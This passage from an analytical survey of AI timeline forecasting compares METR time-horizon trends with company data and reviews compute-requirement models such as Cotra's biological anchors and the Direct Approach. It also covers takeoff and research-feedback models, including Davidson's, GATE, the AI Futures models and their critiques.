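A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 130 days per doubling, models would reach a given horizon on real work about 1.8 years after they reached it on tests. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. At 130 days per doubling, OpenAI's internal horizon should have almost doubled between June and October, but he finds that it grew much more slowly.

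### How comparable are the tasks?

The largest known difference is in whose time the researchers count. METR times newcomers to a project, and according to Naam, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect the time of such experts, a task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might count as one hour on theirs. Removing a tenfold difference would shrink the gaps to factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or about seven to nine months of progress. Because ten is the upper end of Naam's estimate, the remaining gaps are probably larger.

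The tasks also differ. METR needs tasks that a program can check and that a newcomer can understand from the instructions. Company researchers give AI whatever work they need done, which may depend on unwritten knowledge about the project. A lower success rate on such work reflects a real limitation of AI, so a forecaster who wants to predict the effect on research should not correct for it.

Some tasks fail because the request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this. To estimate roughly how much more these failures could matter, we can fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October and Naam's figure of 80% success at 16 minutes. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. Even if a further fifth of all tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be only about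 55 minutes.

That calculation assumes impossible requests are equally common at every length. If long requests are vaguer than short ones, the correction would be larger. That larger correction and the difference in human times could together account for most of the gap.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. On the same fitted curve, doubling the horizon would raise the success rate on 16-minute tasks from 80% to only about 86%. Researchers who learn that a model has improved may start giving it harder tasks of the same length, which could easily hide a gain that small. Four months is also a short period for comparing growth rates. Naam gives good reason to reject a forecast that treats METR's horizon as the length of real jobs, but does not establish that progress on those jobs has permanently fallen behind the benchmark trend.

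### Where the evidence conflicts

A model with a short 80% horizon can still speed up work a lot when people check its results. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes giving instructions for a two-hour task and checking the result, and the model succeeds half the time. If the researcher does the task by hand after every failure, the average time is 15 + 0.5 × 120, or 75 minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast as working alone. So METR's finding that AI mainly assists researchers at Anthropic can be true even if no model could be trusted with a two-hour task.

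The disagreement is over how much gains on tests matter for research. METR's work suggests that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, at least on checkable tasks, and that AI is probably the main reason. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data suggests that models' ability to complete real research tasks is improving more slowly than the tests imply. The evidence comes from different companies, and Anthropic has not published success rates by task length comparable with OpenAI's.

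A company could settle much of this by drawing a few hundred tasks at random from its researchers' actual work and keeping that set fixed. It would record how long the researchers take, remove impossible requests before any model attempts them, and have graders judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Outside evaluators would then run each new model on both this set and METR's tasks. If the time horizons on the two sets grew at the same rate, forecasters could keep the benchmark trend and apply a fixed delay. If the horizon on real work grew more slowly, they would need to use that slower rate.

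Measuring AI's share of the acceleration requires a different experiment. A company could randomly assign research teams with equal staff and compute to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier for several months. The experiment should measure research progress, such as the reduction in compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Researchers would probably object less to using an older model than to working without AI, the condition that undermined METR's trial. The company would lose some progress during the experiment, and the result would show only what the newest model adds over the older one. To separate that effect from higher spending, the company would also need to disclose how fast its research compute and workforce had grown before and after October 2025.

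## Models that set a compute requirement for transformative AI

Some forecasters estimate directly how much effective compute transformative AI would require, because training experiments don't show what level of loss would be enough. They then project how much effective compute developers will have each year and look for the year when it reaches the requirement.

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the calculation is short:

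wait in years = log₁₀(R/C₀) / log₁₀ g

R is the required effective compute, C₀ is the amount available at the start, and g is the yearly growth factor. R and C₀ must be measured relative to the same year's algorithms, because better algorithms lower the requirement.

Suppose that developers start from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about the size of that year's largest training runs:

| Growth of effective compute | Wait for 10³⁰ FLOP | Wait for 10³⁶ FLOP |
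|---|---|---|
| 15× a year | 2.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 4× a year | 5.5 years | 15.4 years |

Raising the requirement a millionfold makes the wait 2.8 times as long at either growth rate. Slowing growth from 15× to 4× a year, roughly what compute alone would provide if algorithms stopped improving, only about doubles the wait. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters more here than uncertainty about growth, and published estimates of the requirement differ by far more than a factor of a million.

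### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimate comes from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative model, meaning one that could raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold. Since nobody had built such a model, Cotra used the computation done by brains and by evolution as reference points, or anchors.

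Three of her six anchors assume an ordinary neural network somewhat larger than a brain. Cotra put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs would probably be less efficient than evolved ones. In existing networks, computation and parameter count rise together. From their ratio she estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

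training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of the model's own experience.
- H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience the model needs before feedback shows whether a change has improved it.
- K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience that a model with P parameters needs. K and α come from experiments on smaller models.

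Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10¹¹ FLOP per second, a horizon of one hour and at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience. But developers might find shortcuts, because human trainers can immediately reward behaviour that only helps later, and a model can build a long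 argument from short steps. OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota 2 used a horizon of about two minutes and beat people at games lasting about 20 minutes. Cotra therefore used separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons.

The other three anchors are simpler:

- **Human lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because models need far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 such lifetimes to read.
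- **Evolution.** She estimated that the nervous systems of all animals together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, which makes 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- **Genome.** This anchor assumes a brain-sized computation but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The horizon is long, as it was for evolution.

Cotra then lowered the probability of small compute requirements, arguing that if a modest training run were enough, some company would already have paid for it. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and reduced the weight on values up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

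| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (median 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (median 1 year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The probabilities are her judgements, though she had some evidence for them. For instance, if the genome anchor were right, the video-game model should have cost only two or three million dollars, but researchers had tried to build such models and failed.

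### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and the most that anyone would spend on a training run. She assumed that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending would each double about every two and a half years, until spending reached 1% of the leading economy's output.

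The main result follows from a rough calculation. At her prices, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. With the better algorithms she expected by then, this would match 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute is the product of three quantities that each double every two and a half years, so it grows 2.3× a year. At that rate, it reaches the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP after another 20 years, in about 2045. Her full model gives a somewhat later median because it includes the larger requirements, the chance that no anchor is enough, and limits on growth.

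*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) summarised the 2020 result as a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The forecast depended heavily on Cotra's assumptions. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability by 2036 was 2% with her conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with her aggressive inputs. With the conservative inputs, the median was 2090.

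In the same update, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so because she had lowered her bar for what would count as transformative, found it more plausible that training on short horizons would be enough, and was surprised by how fast AI had progressed. But she thought regulation and the need for massive investment might still cause delays.

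The new probabilities imply that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* thought the probability drops too steeply after 2040. Nobody can be confident that growth in compute will level off around then, though it may well level off at some point.

### The Direct Approach

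In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates a compute requirement without comparing models to the human brain. It uses a scaling law to estimate how much compute would lower a model's loss enough that a judge could no longer tell its writing from a human expert's over a long text. Epoch AI used the approach in a forecasting model, reasoning that AI able to produce scientific work indistinguishable from that of human scientists would probably be transformative.

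The method works because loss measures how easily a judge can tell the model's text from human text. In the Chinchilla formula, E is the loss that remains with unlimited scale. The excess, L − E, is the average evidence per token that a human wrote the text rather than the model, as weighed by an ideal judge who knows the probabilities of both. This evidence adds up in log odds, so going from even odds to 9 to 1 takes ln 9, or about 2.2. If the excess loss is 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens.

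Human judges need more text than an ideal one. Epoch AI's median guess, from an internal poll, was 53 times as much. A text of k tokens therefore passes the test if

L − E ≤ 2.2 × 53/k

Epoch AI gave k an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600. At the midpoint, the excess loss must fall to about 0.0055, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. Reaching that loss takes at least about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the published Chinchilla constants, which happens to equal Cotra's medium-horizon median. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it takes at least about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP.

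With the Direct Approach's published constants, making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute requirement by about three million. Epoch AI's range for this length, k, by itself spreads the requirement over about 13 orders of magnitude. The approach avoids the brain comparison, but its estimate is hardly more precise than those based on the brain.

Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, because automating good reasoning may take less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. To turn the bound into a central estimate, it moved the requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. This judgement-based adjustment lowers a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP about 500-fold. Epoch AI also took into account that training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The full model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median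 of 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

Developers could not follow this recipe literally. With the published constants, the calculation requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, or about 7,000 times the effective stock of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. With the corrected constants, it still requires about 40 times that stock. The test also covers only what a judge can see in the text. A model might write a paper that reads exactly like a scientist's but reports an experiment that would fail.

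### Objections to the requirements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejects biological anchors altogether. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts, he argues that the amount of computation in a brain is no guide to how much a machine of a different design would need. He also expects major progress to come from new paradigms, which smooth efficiency trends would not capture. He predicts that when AI is two years away, someone will still be publishing biological estimates that put it 30 years away.

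Gundlach and colleagues estimated that LSTMs needed hundreds of times as much compute as early transformers at large scale. If two artificial designs differ that much, the compute a brain uses could easily be a poor guide to what either one needs.

Karnofsky gives the main reply in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but values the method for setting bounds. For example, developers with 10⁴¹ FLOP could run a very wasteful search, and Cotra thought they could improve on evolution, which used huge populations and noisy tests of fitness. This is a good reason to think some very large amount of compute would probably be enough, but it is a weaker defence of the 2050 median. The median depends mostly on the middle anchors, where a different design could change the requirement by several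 orders of magnitude.

Other critics object to the width of Cotra's estimate. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that her combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. At growth of 2.3× a year, crossing 20 orders of magnitude takes 55 years, so a forecast based on such a range rules out very little.

*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* introduces David Roodman's 2020 review, which criticises the way Cotra's report mixes rival anchors. Suppose one anchor gives 10³¹ FLOP and another 10³⁷, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If both are independent measurements of the same quantity, the right combination is 10³⁴ with a standard deviation of 2.1 orders of magnitude. If they are competing theories and only one is right, the forecaster should keep both possibilities, and the standard deviation is 4.2. Cotra treated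 her anchors as competing hypotheses, so the wide distribution is consistent with her assumptions, but she had to choose a probability for each theory with little evidence.

A more practical objection is that training compute alone doesn't determine what a model can do. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, although it probably took less training compute. Cotra also estimated data requirements from early scaling laws that Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected, so she underestimated how much data a model of a given size needs.

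The Chinchilla result also weakens the case for a brain-sized model. One commenter on Cotra's update argued that animals can't easily get more data, because they would have to live longer or take in information faster. Brains may therefore be larger than necessary, and a smaller model with more data might match them. Another commenter replied that a larger brain learns faster from each new experience, which may be the ability that matters. Resolving this dispute could shift the neural-network anchors in either direction.

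Forecasters can try to answer the objection about training compute by counting other improvements as gains in effective compute. This works when the gain is similar across tasks. Reasoning models improved most at mathematics and programming, so no single multiplier describes their gains.

### Which parameters were wrong

Retrospectives have mainly criticized Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson had extended her model to let AI speed up research. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared both forecasters' inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra's and Davidson's projections of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%, or a threefold improvement.

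Cotra warned that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She assumed slower progress than they had found, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative task nobody has yet achieved. This argument was reasonable, but the study's estimate was probably already too low because its target was easy to reach.

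Her spending forecast held up better than those of some professional forecasters. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with forecasts from a tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost about $61 million.

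According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of Davidson's model, gives an even larger gap, about 2.5× expected and 12× observed. The effect on the dates is large even if every anchor stays the same. The table compares the rough version of Cotra's projection given earlier with one that starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, credits algorithms with threefold annual gains since 2020, and grows 10.7× a year:

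| Anchor | Wait from 2025, Cotra's rates | Wait from 2025, later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2 years | already passed |
| Short horizon | 11 years | 2 years |
| Genome | 17 years | 4 years |
| Medium horizon | 20 years | 5 years |
| Long horizon | 30 years | 9 years |
| Evolution | 38 years | 12 years |

The medium-horizon date moves from 2045 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model. The choice of anchor also matters less at the faster rate, because the gap between the short-horizon and evolution dates shrinks from 28 years to 10. However, the longest waits in the last column are too short, because they assume spending will keep growing at its recent pace into the mid-2030s.

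An error in the growth rate was so damaging because it shifted every date in the same direction. Errors in the anchors partly cancelled because some anchors were probably too high and others too low. Astral Codex Ten finds that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the model for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Giving these inputs realistic ranges would have made early dates look more likely.

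The threefold rate is uncertain, but the correction doesn't depend entirely on it. If algorithms improved only 2.1× a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests, the wait for the medium-horizon anchor would be seven years instead of five. The wait would also be longer if efficiency gains depend on scale and the growth of compute slows.

Yudkowsky's objections have a mixed record so far. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has been fairly smooth. But Yudkowsky also expected that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first. That was a good reason to doubt a median of 2050, although the forecast now looks late because deep learning itself advanced quickly.

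Retrospectives can check growth rates but not yet the compute requirement. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback during training, while METR's is the length of task that a trained model can complete. Astral Codex Ten's attempt to check the requirement confuses the two, arguing that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people seconds. If models trained on short horizons turn out to handle long tasks well, that supports the short-horizon anchor. On the later estimates, effective compute would reach that anchor's median around 2027. A few years without transformative AI after that would only weaken the anchor, because its distribution is several orders of magnitude wide.

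According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of compute-based models are now in the 2030s, but influential models still lack independent validation. Some newer models base the compute requirement on measured AI performance instead of the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Forecasters can compare this requirement with new test results every few months, which they could not do with the evolution anchor. They still have to judge how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and an AI that replaces programmers would not necessarily transform the economy.

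## Models in which AI speeds up research and the economy

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster needs to know how fast effective compute will grow. Past growth is a poor guide if AI systems do much of the research, because each improvement then changes how quickly the next one comes. An Automated Coder, for example, would change the trend that forecasters had used to predict its arrival. Several groups have therefore built models that calculate the growth rate instead of assuming it.

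### The research-feedback equation

The models build on a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to algorithmic efficiency. A. Whitfill and colleagues used an equation from the same theory in their main forecast of time horizons, with experimental compute as the input.

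If the input is instead total research effort, R, from people, AI systems and experiments, then

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

As before, λ sets how much adding research effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. If R grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast.

Now suppose that AI does the research. Let λ and β both be 1, so that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, and let the first doubling take 12 months. The later doublings depend on how much research effort grows each time efficiency doubles:

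| Growth in effort per doubling of efficiency | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1.5× | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 2× | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5× | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

In the last row, each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. The times add up to only 60 months, so the equation gives infinite efficiency after five years. Some limit that the equation leaves out would stop this, but progress could be extremely fast before then.

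In general, acceleration sustains itself if (λ/β) × s is greater than 1, where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. This condition doesn't depend on how fast progress is now. A company that doubled its research staff, for example, would halve all the times in the table but stay in the same row. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to argue that progress can be fast when feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, and that feedback can become strong enough before anyone sees progress speed up. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic therefore doesn't show by itself that the process has become self-sustaining.

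### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could arrange it within a year.

The two main inputs are the training compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less compute would be enough for AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson based the first on Cotra's biological anchors, with a best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. For the second, he guessed 10,000 times less, but thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times less was plausible. The evidence for this gap is thin. For instance, GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as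 GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of only about 100 times.

At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can do at that level. It then updates software, hardware and spending. If AI automates half of all research tasks, research output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half. AI can also do far more work on its half than people did, but the human half increasingly limits total output. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output by a further factor of four, to eight times the original. The model also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, after which spending grows faster.

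With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without AI's help and five with it. He ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, which gave a median of 2.9 years and an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. In the median simulation, AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2043. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone rerun the model with other inputs.

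The training requirement has the most influence on the result. When Davidson lowered its median to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the time to cross the gap fell to 1.7 years. The size of the gap has the second-largest influence. If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap slows the transition but brings full automation earlier, because moderately capable AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research.

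Davidson's model leaves out data as an input and assumes no delay between developing AI and using it. He adjusted his forecast for such delays and for the chance of a sudden jump in capability. The median stayed at three years, but the 80% range widened to 0.3 to 20 years.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how investment would respond to better AI, which Davidson had to assume. In this model, an imaginary planner divides the world's income between consumption, AI chips, research and ordinary capital to maximize the total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

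The first of GATE's three parts turns investment into effective compute. It uses the research-feedback equation once for hardware and once for software, measuring effort by research spending. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but someone has to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware. Expanding chip production quickly costs more per chip, and the heat that computers give off sets an ultimate limit.

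The second part turns effective compute into automated tasks. It lets developers replace some training with inference:

capability = C × i^(1/m)

C is the effective compute used for training, i is the inference compute the developer uses as a multiple of the usual amount, and m sets how well inference replaces training. If m is 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute can do what would otherwise take 10³¹ FLOP of training. Epoch AI caps this substitution because, past some point, more inference compute can't make up for a model that is too weak.

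The last part of GATE calculates how much the economy produces as AI takes over tasks, and the planner reinvests some of the gain. The model produces paths for growth, investment and automation that users can change by entering their own assumptions, so it does not make a single forecast. The effective compute needed for full automation probably has the most influence on the dates, because it determines how much effective compute still has to grow. The size of the boom also depends on how well automated tasks can substitute for those that still need people.

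The planner is the least realistic part of GATE. In the basic version, it knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate work, so it can justify enormous investment before AI has earned much, whereas real investors have to guess. Epoch AI offers an optional version with uncertainty and expects it to produce slower investment and automation. GATE also uses a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work would probably appear as AI took over old ones.

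### The AI Futures model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. The accompanying timeline model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do a leading company's programming work better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. The simpler of its two versions extrapolates METR's time horizon to an estimate of the horizon such a coder would need. It also includes the speedup in research as AI improves.

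In many of the model's simulated futures, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. This assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes five months, the time needed to lengthen the horizon is:

| Increase in horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 33 months | 25 months |
| 10,000× | 66 months | 38 months |
| 1,000,000× | 100 months | 44 months |
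| infinite | never | 50 months |

On the faster curve, a millionfold increase in the horizon takes only 19 months longer than a 100-fold increase. Uncertainty about today's horizon, or about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, therefore has little effect on the forecast date.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argues that the arguments for this curve are weak and that it does not fit past data well. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal also objects that the supposedly exponential version is not exponential once the model adds the research speed-up. Another writer reached a similar view independently. While experimenting with the code, the author of *The practical value of flawed models* set the probability of the faster curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

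Some upward bend is plausible, because an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have no finite horizon, and moving from one-month to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than moving from one minute to two. But these reasons don't establish when the bend starts or that each doubling should be 10% faster than the last. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That is reasonable for minor details of the fit, but the choice of curve largely determines the forecast.

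Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, released a revised version in June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared. titotal thought it met some of the objections but not most. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the least bad available, and that publishing it opened the reasoning behind *AI 2027* to correction. This is a good reason to publish the model but a weaker reason to rely on its dates. titotal would want a strong theoretical case or a test against data before basing decisions on such a model.

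In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced an earlier model with the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include the growth of compute and research staff. Effective compute determines the time horizon, which determines how much programming AI can automate. AI labour combines with human labour and experiments to produce better algorithms. The model also tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to try. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive and when AI will later surpass people at research as a whole.

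The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because its projected speedup of research from AI was smaller before that point. Its dates still depend heavily on judgements about what horizon an Automated Coder needs and whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried a version of the AI Futures Model with only eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This suggests that the forecast doesn't depend on most of the original model's detail. However, the result isn't independent support for the forecast, because Kwa based his version on the original.

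### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues do not forecast a date. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if human staff and computing power stopped growing. Three quantities matter:

- the return to research, λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

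If the product of the three is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The researchers set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, gaining one point takes about 15% more compute or a 15% gain in efficiency. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if one more point raises research effort by at least 15%.

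The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when it appeared in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Since the engineers probably overestimated their gain, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

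A gain of 15% per point would compound to about ninefold over 16 points. Anthropic's employees reported a larger, twelvefold gain in October 2026, but that figure comes from informal polls about a stronger model.

The conclusion also depends on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the return is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, a lower estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for training at the largest scale, the threshold rises to 18%. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note on the paper by two of its authors, calls the calibration "very loose". It describes the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the model, and says a rapid and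 extended acceleration cannot be ruled out.

That effect can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI measures how much its research effort depends on AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older inference data that one more index point is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI. Even at 30%, one point would raise research effort by 15% only if the company spent half of its research budget on inference. No developer publishes this share. OpenAI says that the part of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but the starting level is unknown.

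A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% a point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. In this model, feedback of that strength eventually makes algorithmic progress at least 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be with the same growth in staff and compute but no feedback. The calculation also leaves out the income that better AI earns, which developers can spend on more chips.

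A strong feedback loop might also weaken quickly. Suppose training has two steps that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples, and discuss the common complaint that such agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If they do, progress would speed up while easy improvements lasted, then slow down unless AI learned to make the harder ones.

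### Do experiments hold back AI researchers?

The main technical dispute is about how much it would help to add AI researchers without also adding computing power for experiments. Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

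Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, whichever input is scarce sets a ceiling on output. If σ is 1 or more, additional labour always helps, though by less and less. A standard formula for research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both relative to their present levels. The formula gives them equal weight at the start. With compute fixed, more labour has these effects:

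| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.8× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2.6 | 4.6× | about 330× |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity using data from leading AI companies. One version gave about 2.6, which would easily allow an explosion in research. The other accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments and gave approximately zero, which would nearly rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

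Researchers who expect a weak limit argue that AI could choose experiments better, catch mistakes in them before they run, and learn more from small models. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson thought it more likely than not that AI able to do all cognitive work would set off a self-sustaining acceleration in software alone. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that this acceleration would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

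Part of the case for a strong limit is the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found, which can make a good idea look unimpressive in a small test. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, they become more expensive, and cheaper computation doesn't allow many more of them. Even if AI found new algorithms quickly, they might be of little use without larger training runs.

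Past data can't easily settle the dispute because companies increased staff and compute together. If labour increases tenfold, the gains at elasticities of 0.67 and 2.6 differ by only a factor of two, which other changes at a company could hide. If it increases a thousandfold, they differ by a factor of almost 90. An early speed-up from AI labour would therefore be weak evidence of how far the process could go. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

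### From capable AI to a transformed economy

AI research could accelerate without transforming the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. They think that in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow abilities.

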